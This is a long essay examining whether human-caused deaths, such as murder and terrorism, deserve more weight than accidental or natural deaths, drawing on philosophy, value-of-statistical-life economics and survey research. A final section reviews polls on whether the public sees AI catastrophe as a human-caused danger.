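Suppose a warning has a 50% chance of saving a hiker from the gunman and a 60% chance of saving one from the rocks, and each hiker is equally likely to face either danger. Each then has a 25% chance of survival if Carla always warns the hiker facing the gunman, and a 30% chance if she always warns the one facing the rocks. Both hikers should therefore ask her to warn the one facing the rocks, unless they think being murdered is more than 1.2 times as bad as dying in a rockfall.

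Some people may think so. The lightning experiment suggests that people can care about how they are harmed as well as how much they lose, but its participants never said how much extra risk they would accept to avoid an artificial cause. An extra 20% is a lot of risk to accept for the difference between two equally quick deaths.

Even if Carla favoured victims of wrongdoing only to break ties, Ben would be worse off. He would have a 50% chance of surviving if she tossed a coin, but none if she always put those victims first. He could reasonably accept losing to someone who was easier to save, but it is harder to justify telling him that he comes second because nobody is trying to kill him.

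### Harms that a society produces

Carla played no part in either danger, but governments and voters often have. The philosopher Thomas Pogge thinks this makes a moral difference.

Pogge (2001), in *Relational Conceptions of Justice*, starts from the fact that citizens of a democracy both live under its rules and impose them on one another. When we think of ourselves as living under the rules, we tend to want whichever rules give everyone the best quality of life, but when we think of ourselves as imposing them, we tend to think that harms we inflict through them matter more than harms we merely fail to prevent. Pogge thinks most theories of justice consider only the first point of view, and he wants to give weight to both. According to *Health and Global Justice*, he thinks this gives us especially stringent responsibilities to remedy health problems we contribute to.

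In the 2004 version of his paper, Pogge illustrates the idea with people who lack a vital nutrient. In one scenario, the law forbids them to buy the foods that contain it. In another, badly designed economic rules leave them too poor to buy those foods. In a third, they have a treatable genetic condition that stops their bodies from absorbing the nutrient, and their society doesn't provide the treatment. The shortage could be equally harmful and equally cheap to fix in all three cases. Pogge still thinks that the shortage is most unjust when the law causes it, and that society then has more reason to correct it.

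This kind of priority comes from the rescuer's own part in the harm, so it doesn't favour human-caused deaths in general. If Carla had kicked loose the stones that started the rockfall, her responsibility would be a reason to warn Ben instead of Anna. A government that approved a weak levee may have a stronger duty to the people living behind it than to the possible victims of a foreign bomber, though the bomber's crime is much worse. It may also have this stronger duty to residents of buildings that its officials wrongly certified as safe in an earthquake.

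Deaths from poverty are also hard to classify. People often think of them as natural or unintended, but Oberman notes that economists who disagree fiercely about the causes of poverty broadly agree that violence, discrimination and misgovernment play a crucial role. If rich countries impose trade rules that make poverty worse, then under Pogge's argument their governments could have more reason to prevent deaths abroad from diseases that are cheap to treat than deaths at home from lone killers.

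It is hard to decide what a society has produced. Bascara, in a thesis on Pogge's work, asks how we can hold rich nations and their citizens collectively responsible for severe poverty when they have not acted together to cause it. A voter who opposed a bad safety law doesn't seem responsible in the same way as the minister who wrote it. Pogge can reply that citizens impose their laws jointly, whether or not each approves of every effect. This reply is more convincing for a national safety law than for the combined effects of many countries' trade policies.

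Another problem is that for almost any death, there is some rule that would have prevented it. A government could have banned a dangerous heater that it allowed on the market, or houses that it allowed on a flood plain. Whether it produced the resulting deaths or only failed to prevent them depends on what it should have done, and people disagree about that. The distinction is clearest in extreme cases, such as when officials poison a water supply or a meteorite hits a town.

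### Fear as a weapon

Terrorism might deserve special weight for a different reason. *Terrorism and Moral Distinctiveness* (2025) roughly defines terrorism as intentional violence against civilians or other innocent people, used to create fear in others and to advance a political, social or ideological goal. An ordinary murderer may intentionally attack an innocent person without trying to frighten anyone else.

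In his 2006 essay "Is Terrorism Morally Distinctive?", Samuel Scheffler describes terrorists as killing some people to frighten many more, in the hope that the fear will weaken or destroy a social order. Public Seminar's *The Specter of Fear* (2015) explains that Scheffler drew on Thomas Hobbes's account of the state of war, and that he thought terror and panic could break down everyday social life. If he is right, a terrorist attack does harm that an equally deadly gas explosion doesn't, because it makes people afraid of one another. They stop travelling, meeting and trusting strangers, and so lose much of what makes ordinary life possible.

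Critics can accept all this and still deny that fear is what makes terrorism so terrible. E-International Relations' *War and Terrorism* calls deliberate violence against innocent people the worst thing about terrorism, but adds that this may not distinguish it morally from other violence. Armies have also bombed civilians, and murderers kill innocent people for money. Scheffler could respond that fear can make terrorism different without being the worst thing about it.

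The fear that an attack spreads harms the living. Suppose a bomb kills 20 people on a train, and investigators wrongly blame a gas leak. The passengers have lost just as much as the victims of a known attack, and the bomber has wronged them just as badly, but the attack hasn't harmed everyone else by spreading the fear he wanted. Analysts who agree with Scheffler should therefore count the fear as a separate harm. They shouldn't give each death extra weight, because fear doesn't rise in proportion to the number of deaths. An attack that kills three people may frighten a country as much as one that kills 30.

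Natural disasters and epidemics can also frighten people and disrupt their lives. Scheffler's defenders can reply that terrorists use fear to control people, whereas a virus has no aims, and that living under someone's threats is worse than living with a natural danger. *Terrorism and Its Claims to “Distinctive Significance”* attributes a related concern to the philosopher Karen Jones, about how terrorism disrupts what she calls "basal security". This would be a good reason to treat a bombing campaign as worse than equally deadly storms, but it gives Carla no reason to warn Anna first if the gunman wants only Anna's death and nobody will ever hear of it.

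### Comparing the arguments with the survey answers

These arguments are about what people ought to do, but each also gives us an idea of how people who accept it would answer surveys.

| What people might care about | Answers we would then expect | What researchers found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongs, as bad in themselves | Murder above rail accidents, and terrorism above traffic accidents | Murder did not reliably rank above rail, and terrorism weighed about the same as traffic |
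| Victims who suffer a wrong | Similar weights for equally deliberate killings | Mass-shooting deaths weighed more than deaths from international terrorism |
| Harms their own society produced | More weight when their own side was responsible | Baron's participants supported a larger sacrifice, but Dutch households offered more to stop drilling than climate change |
| Fear as a weapon | Terrorism above accidents | Terrorism weighed about the same as traffic, and less than environmental disasters such as oil spills |

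The comparison of terrorism with traffic is the most informative. If people gave more weight to deaths caused by worse wrongs, they should have valued preventing terrorism deaths much more than preventing traffic deaths. The British comparison of murder with rail accidents is weaker evidence, because the ranking depended on how the researchers averaged the answers.

People might still think that every wrongful death deserves the same extra weight, however serious the wrong. Deaths caused by a careless driver and by a terrorist would then count equally, which fits Viscusi's results. This view doesn't fit the Swedish results, where people valued preventing road deaths less than preventing deaths from cardiac arrest. It also doesn't explain why Americans gave different weights to two kinds of deliberate killing. Beliefs about how large each danger is and which remedies work probably affect these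 comparisons more than the seriousness of the wrong does.

This seems to conflict with the evidence that blame helps produce the premium, but someone can react to a culprit without comparing how wrong different acts are. When she reads in a survey that a company is polluting the sea, she gets angry and offers more money. When she has to choose between preventing terrorism deaths and traffic deaths in another survey, she may think about her own commute, or about whether the police can stop bombers. People's anger depends on which details they see, so it can raise an offer in one survey and make no difference in another. Someone who had settled on a moral weight for wrongful deaths would apply it in both.

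Surveys could also miss a moral view that people hold. If everyone agreed with Tadros that intentional harm should break ties, the average weight on a wrongful death would be only slightly above 1. Estimates like Viscusi's, which could easily be off by 20% or more, are too imprecise to show a difference that small. A measured ratio close to two, however, is much larger than a tie-break would produce, so other motives or mistaken beliefs must explain most of it, unless people accept a far stronger priority than the philosophers in Oberman's list do.

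None of this shows whether a wrongful death really is worse. A juror might convict a defendant because she dislikes his face, and he could still be guilty. Similarly, people might support a premium out of anger or fear even though there is a good argument for one. Even if their answers had matched the seriousness of the wrongs perfectly, we would have learned only that they believed in the distinction, not whether they were right.

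Someone who feels strongly that Carla should warn Anna may offer that feeling as evidence that wrongs are bad in themselves. Segev suggests that the feeling could come from the side effects of real crimes, which often cause more anxiety than accidents that do the same direct harm. Even if we stipulate that the gunman will die that evening and that nobody will hear about the murder, we may still respond to him as we would to a typical murderer. Segev also compares a wrongdoer who would cause one victim to lose an arm with an accident that would cause another to lose an arm and a finger. He thinks we should prevent the accident, which suggests that any extra reason to prevent the wrong is weak.

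Intuitions on the other side can also be doubted. When people choose between saving 100 and 101 lives, they may focus on the count and overlook a real difference between murder and accident. Oberman's example is consistent with Sen's view, and with the view that Anna would suffer a wrong that Ben would not, if the extra badness of a murder is small. But in that case neither view supports a weight anywhere near two. Pogge and Scheffler could support much larger differences in particular cases, but only with evidence that a society's rules helped to cause the deaths, or that an attack would leave many other people living in fear.

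## Should public policy give extra weight to human-caused deaths?

Governments probably should not raise the value of a statistical life (VSL) for human-caused deaths, even if the public sincerely thinks those deaths are worse. This would mean accepting more deaths overall, and there are better ways to respond to the fear and anger behind much of the extra value people place on preventing them. Governments can still have good reasons to spend more on preventing an attack than on preventing an equally deadly flood, because they can deter attackers and because an attack may do more damage beyond the deaths.

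### Ten deaths or fifteen

Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes that cost the same. One would prevent 10 deaths from terrorism and the other 15 deaths from floods. If every death counts equally, the flood programme is better. If a terrorism death counts twice as much as a flood death, the ranking reverses:

terrorism programme = 10 × 2 = 20

flood programme = 15 × 1 = 15

The government then chooses the terrorism programme, and five more people die than if it had chosen the other one.

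Any weight above 1.5 has this effect. In Viscusi's survey, the ratio varied from 1.2 to 2.0 with people's experience of hurricanes and views on compensation, so the choice could depend on which respondents an analyst treated as typical.

A supporter of the premium can accept the five extra deaths, since governments often give up chances to save lives for other things people value. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff points out in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety* (2006) that a speed limit of 10 miles an hour would almost eliminate fatal road accidents, but nobody seriously proposes one. The benefit of driving faster is obvious, though, while a supporter of the premium still has to explain what the public gets in return for the five extra deaths.

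### Fear of harmless water

One possible reason to give human-caused deaths extra weight is peace of mind. In *Trouble in Happyville*, Portney (1992) imagined a town of 1,000 adults whose drinking water contains a natural substance. They all believe it may be causing cancer, and each really would pay $1,000 a year to remove it. The world's ten best risk assessors, including several who work for an environmental campaign group, find no evidence that it causes cancer. Officials have explained this repeatedly, but the residents don't trust them. Portney asked whether removing the substance would be worth $1 million a year, nothing, or something in between.

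In *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food* (2008), the economist Olof Johansson-Stenman takes a middle position. He argues that people's well-being depends on both the actual risk and the risk they perceive, because fear itself makes them worse off. In an earlier working paper, *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?* (2003), he assumed that governments should serve people's expected welfare rather than their preferences, and accepted that this is sometimes paternalistic.

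Suppose each resident's $1,000 is made up of $500 to avoid cancer, $200 for peace of mind and the $300 she would save by no longer buying bottled water. The $500 to avoid cancer buys nothing, because there are no cancers to prevent. The other $500 is a real benefit, so treating the water is worth $500,000 a year to the town. A treatment plant that costs $400,000 a year would be worth building, but one that costs $700,000 would not, even though the residents would gladly pay for it.

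Salanié and Treich (2009) reached a similar conclusion in *Regulation in Happyville* about an official who relies on his own beliefs instead of the residents'. He may still clean the water, because he has to consider how people respond to regulation. The bottled water in the example is one such response.

The same reasoning applies to terrorism. Any extra money people would pay because they overestimate how many deaths a programme would prevent brings no benefit. If they would pay more because bombings frighten them, the programme may bring a real benefit, but only if it makes them less afraid.

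Some economists object to officials correcting the public's valuations at all. Law & Liberty's *Can Behavioral Economics Justify the Unbound Regulator?* quotes Dudley and Mannix, who say an honest analysis reports "what consumers think, not what the regulator thinks consumers should think". They were criticising regulators who override people's choices for their own good. Their objection is most persuasive when people are buying protection for themselves. *The value of a statistical life* (Sunstein, 2013) calls regulations "Easy Cases" when the beneficiaries have to pay for them. Forcing people to buy more protection than they want hardly helps them.

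The choice between the terrorism and flood programmes isn't an easy case in this sense, because taxpayers who feel strongly about terrorism would be giving up other people's protection from floods as well as their own money.

Viscusi and Gayer (2016) argue in *Rational Benefit Assessment for an Irrational World* that agencies have sometimes adopted arbitrary and excessive values when people's choices were biased, and that agencies should test such valuations before using them. An obvious test for the premium on preventing terrorism deaths would be whether people still want it after learning how many deaths each programme would prevent.

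Portney also asked about a version in which the substance came from a factory whose owner was sued. If removing it is worth $1 million a year because residents would pay that much, should the owner owe that much in annual damages, even though the substance appears to be harmless? Anyone who says no has to explain why the residents' fear should count when they pay for the treatment themselves but not when a company pays. Adding a premium for human causes would increase the damages further, even though the factory had poisoned nobody.

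### Deaths that deserve special attention

People will pay extra to avoid deaths that they especially dread, can't control, didn't choose to risk or consider unfairly distributed. In *Bad Deaths*, Sunstein (1997) argues that some of these judgements are confused. Hardly any risk is completely uncontrollable or involuntary, so the question is how much people would have to sacrifice to avoid it. An airline passenger can't fly the plane, for example, but she could have taken a train. A family on a flood plain could move, but might have to give up their jobs.

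Sunstein still thinks deaths deserve special attention if they impose high costs on other people, follow unusual pain and suffering, or make the distribution of risk unfair. None of these criteria depends on whether humans caused the death. A natural disease can kill more painfully than a bomb, and floods may mainly kill people too poor to live anywhere safer. If floods do, Sunstein's criteria could strengthen the case for the flood programme.

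His list leaves out wrongdoing. Someone who is furious that a company hid a gas leak may understand how large the risk was and how much it would have cost to avoid, and still think that preventing the company's wrongdoing should take priority. Wolff takes this kind of reaction more seriously.

### Blame on the railways

In the decade before Wolff wrote, train accidents killed about six British passengers a year, while about 3,500 people a year died on the roads. When researchers asked around 1,000 people to guess the number of passenger deaths in train accidents, the average answer was 99, even with extreme guesses excluded.

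The rail industry had spent about £585 million on equipment to reduce the risk of a train passing a red light and hitting another train. This cost between £5 million and £20 million per life saved, depending on the method of calculation. A more ambitious system would have cost nearly £100 million per passenger life saved. The standard British value of preventing a death was about £1 million, so giving rail deaths double weight would still have justified spending only about £2 million per life.

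Safety measures could also backfire. After a broken rail derailed a train at Hatfield, killing four people, the industry imposed speed limits across the network while it checked the track. Train services became so unreliable that many passengers drove instead. According to one estimate, for which Wolff could find no original source, the switch to driving may have caused as many as five extra road deaths in the first month.

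Wolff argues that spending so much on rail safety can be judged irrational only if the sole purpose of safety policy is to reduce the risk of death. He suggests that the public may also care about fear, blame and shame.

He argues that fear can be hard to reduce with information because people distrust officials and experts, so expensive and almost useless safety devices might be the cheapest way to reassure them. This is possible, but someone has to do the calculation. Armed guards or constant safety warnings could also make passengers more anxious. If a measure does reassure people, analysts can count the reassurance without giving any death extra weight.

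Blame depends on how the danger came about. Wolff gives the example of house fires, which can be caused by rodents chewing through wires, careless electrical work or arson. A society might put preventing arson first, even if checking the wiring would save more lives. He thinks many people would want to prioritize preventing malicious harm, and doubts that current spending on preventing murder and terrorism would meet a limit of £1 million per life saved.

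But he also sees a wish to reduce uncertainty as another possible reason for this priority. When arsonists are at large, nobody can predict what will happen next. The same is true of sharks near a beach, although we don't usually hold sharks morally responsible, so this reason applies to natural dangers too.

Shame can also lead to high spending. People may be ashamed that their country allowed a train crash to happen, and a company or regulator may do almost anything to avoid a disaster in its own field. This may make sense for a rail regulator, which can't give its budget to hospitals, but a government that can move money between railways and hospitals has much less justification for it. Shame also isn't a reason to favour preventing human-caused deaths in general, since Wolff accepts that people can feel it after a natural disaster too.

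In Wolff's model, the cause of a danger matters only if it affects people's fear, blame or shame. Even on his account, then, knowing that humans caused a danger is not enough to justify extra spending. Wolff wants to describe these reactions accurately first, and leaves open how far governments should act on them. He thinks that multiplying the value of preventing a death is a crude way to account for them.

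### Whether experts may overrule the public

Another defence of the premium is that a democracy should respect its citizens' values. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) criticised Sunstein's proposal to give experts more authority over risk regulation. They argued that expert cost-benefit analysis separates the law from people's ideas of a good society. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) added that anyone committed to democracy can't dismiss public perceptions of risk as mere failures of reasoning.

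Someone who wants strict rules for a chemical plant, for example, may know exactly how small the risk is but object to the owner making money by exposing the neighbours to it.

Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that cultural differences in what people fear result from imperfect reasoning, partly because people influence one another. That may be true of many beliefs about how dangerous a plant is. But her objection to the owner's profit is a moral view, and better statistics wouldn't show it was wrong.

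Even a sincere moral view doesn't automatically belong in the value of a statistical life (VSL). Rich people will pay more for safety than poor people, but regulators don't usually value their lives more highly. *Dollars and Death* (Posner and Sunstein, 2004) quotes the US Environmental Protection Agency as preferring not to vary the value by age, health, sex or socioeconomic status. An agency that ignores these differences in what people will pay would have to explain why it counts the extra they would pay out of anger at human-caused deaths.

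Posner and Sunstein think agencies should stop using a single value for every death and take account of dread, pain and the losses of people who depended on the victim. But they acknowledge that a uniform value gives some protection against interest groups. If terrorism deaths officially counted double, companies that sell security equipment would have a strong reason to call as many dangers as possible terrorism.

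Kahan and colleagues also offer an argument for Sunstein's side, that expert analysis can protect the law from divisive fights over whose vision of society it should endorse. One group might want extra weight for deaths caused by oil companies and another for deaths caused by foreign terrorists. Each could see the official weight as a judgement on its values.

Another reason for caution is that public demands can reflect temporary panic. Zeckhauser and Sunstein argue that the public will predictably demand a strong response after a terrorist attack, even if the danger doesn't justify one, and that governments tend to overreact when they can get credit for acting. A weight based on opinion soon after an attack could keep influencing spending long after the panic had passed. Mueller and Stewart, in *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy*, think it is understandable for ordinary people to let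 emotion overwhelm analysis, but irresponsible for officials to do so, because it leads to deaths.

A government can respect voters without changing the VSL. It can publish the number of deaths each programme would prevent and let elected politicians decide. If they prefer the terrorism programme, they can defend that choice knowing that five more people are expected to die. Doubling the VSL makes those deaths harder to see, because the terrorism programme then appears to have larger benefits.

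### Reasons to spend more without weighting deaths

Deterrence can justify extra spending on preventing human-caused deaths even when every death counts equally. Catching one bomber may discourage others, and fining one careless company may make its competitors more careful, but building a flood barrier doesn't make heavy rain less likely. If the terrorism programme also deterred attacks that would have killed six people, it would prevent 16 deaths in total, compared with the flood programme's 15.

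Attackers can also adapt in ways that make protection less useful. Suppose guards prevent 10 deaths at railway stations, but the bombers go to a market instead and kill four people. The guards have prevented only six deaths overall. Breaking up the group might prevent attacks at both places. Analysts therefore need to estimate what attackers would do with and without each programme.

Attacks can also cause large economic losses. In Mueller and Stewart's figures for September 11, the value of the lives lost was only a tenth of the total loss. Preventing these losses is a legitimate reason to spend money. But floods also destroy homes and close businesses, so analysts should include economic losses when assessing both counterterrorism and flood protection.

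Regulators can also estimate fear separately. In *Fear Assessment*, Adler (2004) points out that they already put a money value on minor symptoms such as headaches and coughs. He proposes that they also estimate how many days of fear a policy would prevent and multiply these "fear-days" by a standard price based on surveys. If an attack would frighten 200,000 people for 10 days each, preventing it would avoid 2 million fear-days. At an invented price of $20 a day, that benefit would be worth $40 million, however many people the attack would have killed.

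Adler doesn't think perceived risk should decide policy, because fear is only one of many things that affect people's welfare. But he also rejects analyses that count only deaths, injuries and the cost of compliance.

Holding people accountable for the risks they create is another legitimate aim. If a factory owner neglects a storage tank and taxpayers pay to replace it, the owner saves money by being careless. Making the owner pay gives other companies a reason to look after their tanks. Posner and Sunstein argue that tort law, which lets victims or their families sue for damages, should deter such behaviour as well as provide compensation. Giving human-caused deaths extra weight in a public budget wouldn't deter it, because taxpayers would still pay for the owner's neglect.

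### Learning what caused a loss

People may also become more careful when they learn that human choices caused a harm. Diekert, Goeschl and König-Kersting (2025), in *Attribution to anthropogenic causes helps prevent adverse events*, tested this in an online game with 3,031 participants. They were interested in attribution science, which estimates how much human activity contributed to events such as heatwaves.

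Participants played two rounds in pairs, with a new partner for the second. The safe choice paid $1. The risky choice paid $3 if the partner played safe, but if both players took the risk, neither got anything. A computer also drew a ball from an urn with 60 green balls and 40 red ones. If the ball was red, both players got nothing, regardless of their choices. Players knew these odds and that about 40% of people made the risky choice.

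In the first round, 614 participants took the risk and got nothing. The researchers told some of them what had caused the loss and recorded how many switched to the safe choice in the second round.

| What the player learned about the loss | Share who switched to the safe choice |
| --- | --- |
| Both players' risky choices caused it | 45% |
| A red ball caused it | 24% |
| The risky choices and a red ball both occurred | 34% |
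| Nothing about the cause | 32% |

The information didn't help players predict the second round, because each had a new partner and the odds hadn't changed. But players who learned that people had caused the loss were much more likely to play safe than those who learned that the urn had. Diekert and colleagues calculated that learning of a human cause reduced the chance of another human-caused loss from 29.4% to 17.9%.

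The overall benefit of revealing causes was much smaller, because players who learned of a natural cause seemed to become less careful, although the evidence for this was weaker. With the odds that players were given, about 37.5% of losses after a risky choice would come only from the players' choices, 37.5% only from the urn and 25% from both. If everyone learned the cause, the share who switched would be:

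(0.375 × 45%) + (0.375 × 24%) + (0.25 × 34%) = about 34%

That is only 2 percentage points more than when nobody learned the cause, so investigations may make people more careful mainly when the cause turns out to be human.

Everyone in the experiment who learned that people had caused the loss had helped to cause it, so they may have felt guilt or regret instead of anger at someone else. Diekert and colleagues also note that the cause is rarely so certain in real climate disasters, and that one person has almost no effect on the climate. The stakes were a few dollars rather than lives. Still, the experiment gives a reason to investigate accidents and publish the findings. If investigations prevent future deaths, analysts can count each death prevented at the ordinary value.

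People may also place some value on knowing the cause for its own sake. After the final round, when they could no longer use the information, players who had taken the risk and lost bid an average of 9 cents to learn the cause.

### Counting the same harm twice

An analyst who includes fear, deterrence and economic losses separately, and also raises the VSL because people care about them, counts them twice. As an invented example of how much this can matter, suppose the terrorism programme directly prevents 10 deaths and deters attacks that would have killed two more people, and the VSL is $14 million for every death.

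| Benefit | Terrorism programme | Flood programme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths prevented, including by deterrence | 12 | 15 |
| Value of preventing those deaths | $168 million | $210 million |
| Economic losses avoided | $60 million | $40 million |
| Fear avoided | $40 million | $5 million |
| Total | $268 million | $255 million |

The terrorism programme is slightly better, even though it prevents fewer deaths and every death counts equally. The other benefits make up the difference.

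Suppose the analyst also doubles the VSL for terrorism to $28 million, because survey respondents gave terrorism deaths twice the weight. The programme's total rises to $436 million. But if respondents were thinking about panic, closed stations and further attacks, the extra $168 million includes harms already in the table. If the terrorism programme prevented only six deaths and its other benefits stayed the same, it would still be worth more than the flood programme with the doubled value. Without the doubling, it would be worth $184 million, far less than the flood programme.

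Raising the value of a statistical life (VSL) for human-caused deaths, without counting reduced fear and economic damage separately, would avoid double counting but be less accurate. With a single multiplier, the estimated value of those benefits would rise in proportion to the number of deaths prevented, and it would be hard to check how much each contributes.

Using several multipliers can count the same reaction twice. In its 2000 proposal on arsenic in drinking water, the Environmental Protection Agency listed several reasons why preventing a cancer death might be worth more than the agency's standard value, including dread and the involuntary nature of the risk. Posner and Sunstein report that the agency saw no consensus among economists on how to combine them. If an analyst multiplied the value by 1.5 for dread and by another 1.5 for involuntariness, each death would count 2.25 times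 as much. But people tend to dread risks they didn't choose, so the two multipliers would partly measure the same reaction.

Deterrence can also be counted twice across different areas of law. Posner and Sunstein say that tort law, regulation and criminal law should ideally work together to discourage dangerous behaviour by the right amount. If a company already expects to pay for all the harm it causes, a safety rule based on a doubled VSL could force it to spend more to prevent a death than the government would spend to prevent any other death.

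## Does the public see AI catastrophe as a human-caused danger?

Most Americans are worried about an AI catastrophe, and more of them fear people using AI to do harm than fear AI acting by itself. This suggests that many see the danger as human-caused, but it doesn't establish that they value preventing it more for that reason. The most relevant polls and experiments don't compare what people would pay to prevent deaths from AI with what they would pay to prevent the same number of deaths from a natural cause. Research on blame is also inconclusive, because people are less outraged when an algorithm does wrong than when a person does, yet they want self-driving cars to be several times safer than human drivers.

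### Worry in 2026

In a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults in September 2026, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, and 17% called it almost certain, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In December 2025, YouGov, a polling company, found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity.

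Americans also support restrictions on AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults consider it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. But about as many said the same about protecting workers, so people may want tighter rules to protect their jobs as well as their lives.

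None of these questions specified how much people would have to give up for slower AI development. They would lose something, such as earlier access to a medicine, but respondents may have assumed that the companies would bear the losses. The pollsters also didn't ask the same people whether they would accept an equal sacrifice to prevent a natural pandemic. Without that comparison, strong support for AI regulation could simply reflect a belief that the danger is large.

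Many people who say they expect disaster from AI don't treat it as urgent. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken in May and June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. That is roughly 1 in 13 of those who expected extinction, so they seem barely more likely than voters in general to name AI as a top issue.

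Changes in worry over time also count against the idea that people worry about AI because humans cause the danger. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. AI was just as much a human creation in 2023, so the increase among liberals must come from something else, such as news about AI, new beliefs about the risk or a change in who governs. In *Support for AI Development*, Jones (2026) surveyed 11 Americans a day for two years and found that Republicans' support for developing AI overtook Democrats' in December 2024, a month after the Republicans won the presidency and Congress.

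### People using AI, or AI acting alone

In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. The first group has intentional harm in mind, which is closer to terrorism than to an industrial accident. The second group may be thinking of an accident, a developer's negligence, or a machine with aims of its own.

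People who chose one danger may also worry about the other. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Those who chose misuse may also have found it easier to picture, because criminals already use AI. When YouGov interviewed people in Britain about AI, 32% raised misuse such as fraud, scams and deepfakes. Some people who say they fear humans using AI to harm humanity may be thinking partly of scams, such as fake calls from a bank.

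People who fear autonomous AI could still blame the leaders of the companies that build it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in those leaders. In the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. If a company's head believes that its product could kill everyone and the company builds it anyway, a resulting disaster looks more like recklessness than bad luck. But neither poll included a question about who would be at fault after a catastrophe, or whether the deaths would be worse than deaths from an earthquake.

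### AI among other threats to humanity

Concern about AI is widespread, but people have usually ranked other causes of extinction as more likely. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (August 2025) let 1,128 Americans choose up to three causes from a list. An earlier survey, *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024), asked 1,452 British adults to name three causes unprompted.

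| Cause of extinction | Americans choosing from a list, 2025 | Britons answering unprompted, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war or weapons of mass destruction | 55% | 42% |
| Climate change | 34% | 58% |
| Pandemic | 26% | 37% |
| Asteroid or other cosmic event | 22% | 25% |
| AI | 16% | 9% |
| Volcano, tsunami or other natural disaster | 15% | 10% |

In both countries, AI ranked about level with natural disasters on Earth and below asteroids. Human-caused dangers appear both at the top of the table and near the bottom, so people weren't ranking causes by whether humans are responsible, and had no reason to, since the questions were about likelihood. Both surveys predate the AI industry's public warnings of autumn 2026, and AI might rank higher now. Rethink Priorities, which also employs Elsey and Moss, reported that in an American poll in April 2023, only 4% picked AI as the most likely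 cause of extinction, and 72% worried little or not at all about its effects in daily life.

A separate 2023 YouGov poll gives a better clue, because it asked Americans both how concerned they were about each cause and how likely they thought it was. Rethink Priorities reports the AI figures.

| Cause of extinction | At least somewhat concerned | At least somewhat likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 46% | 44% |
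| An act of God | 42% | 62% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% | More than AI |
| Global inability to have children | 31% | 36% |

People thought an asteroid was more likely than AI to wipe out humanity, but they were more concerned about AI. Likelihood alone therefore doesn't seem to explain their concern. We would expect this pattern if people cared more about preventing human-caused extinction.

Other explanations are at least as good. Worrying about an act of God may seem pointless because nobody can stop one, whereas a government can regulate AI. People may also expect AI to cause trouble within their lifetimes and an asteroid only in the distant future. Rethink Priorities also points out that respondents who say they are "concerned" can mean that an outcome is probable, that it would be terrible or that they feel anxious. Someone worried about losing her job to AI might also say she is concerned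 about it ending humanity.

### How bad people think extinction would be

The main experiments on how people judge human extinction leave out its cause. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Most participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying.

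The second difference involves fewer deaths, but only it includes the loss of all future generations. Suppose a participant gives the deaths of everyone now alive a badness of 100, counts each death equally and gives the loss of humanity's future a badness of *F*:

first difference = 80

second difference = 20 + *F*

She should choose the second difference only if *F* is more than 60. Just 23% of British participants and 19% of American participants chose it. If we take their answers literally, most participants thought losing humanity's entire future was less bad than the deaths of 60% of people alive today.

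Many changed their answers when the researchers drew attention to the future. After a reminder about long-term consequences, 50% of the British group and 39% of the American group chose the second difference. When the scenario included a very long and much happier future for the survivors, the shares rose to 77% and 67%. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people normally focus on the immediate victims and overlook what would come afterwards.

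Parfit, who devised this comparison, used a nuclear war as his example. Schubert and colleagues wrote "a catastrophe" because they saw no reason to specify its nature, so their results don't show whether people would judge extinction by AI more harshly than extinction by an asteroid. Participants may have imagined a cause, and the rankings suggest that many would have thought of nuclear war, in which case their answers are already about a human-caused disaster.

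One version of the experiment gives reason to doubt that the results for seals and dolphins apply to human extinction. When the victims were zebras, 44% of the British group and 35% of the American group thought the final step to extinction was the greater loss, roughly twice the share who thought so when the victims were people. With animals, people seem to think more about the species and less about each death. That may be why they offer some of the money to save a species from hunters or polluters, and they may not think the same way about an AI catastrophe that kills their families.

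People want governments to prevent extinction, but how strongly depends on the question. In a study by Schubert and colleagues, 183 Americans rated funding to reduce the risk as more important than funding for areas such as education and health care, with an average of 5.4 on a scale where 4 meant equally important. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, which covers five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China, found more modest support. People wanted society to devote far more resources to preventing extinction, but saw it as only one of several important issues. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and thought it would have to be around 30% before prevention became the highest priority. There is no comparison between natural and human causes in the abstract.

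The 5% also conflicts with an earlier result. Elsey and Moss report that in previous American research by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance that AI alone would cause extinction by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. The chance of extinction from AI can't be higher than the chance of extinction from all causes. The two results come from different people answering different questions, so they don't show that any individual was inconsistent. But if estimates of the risk vary this much between surveys, it would be very hard for a researcher measuring willingness to pay to prevent an AI catastrophe to tell a premium from a belief that the risk is high.

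### Dividing a budget between risks

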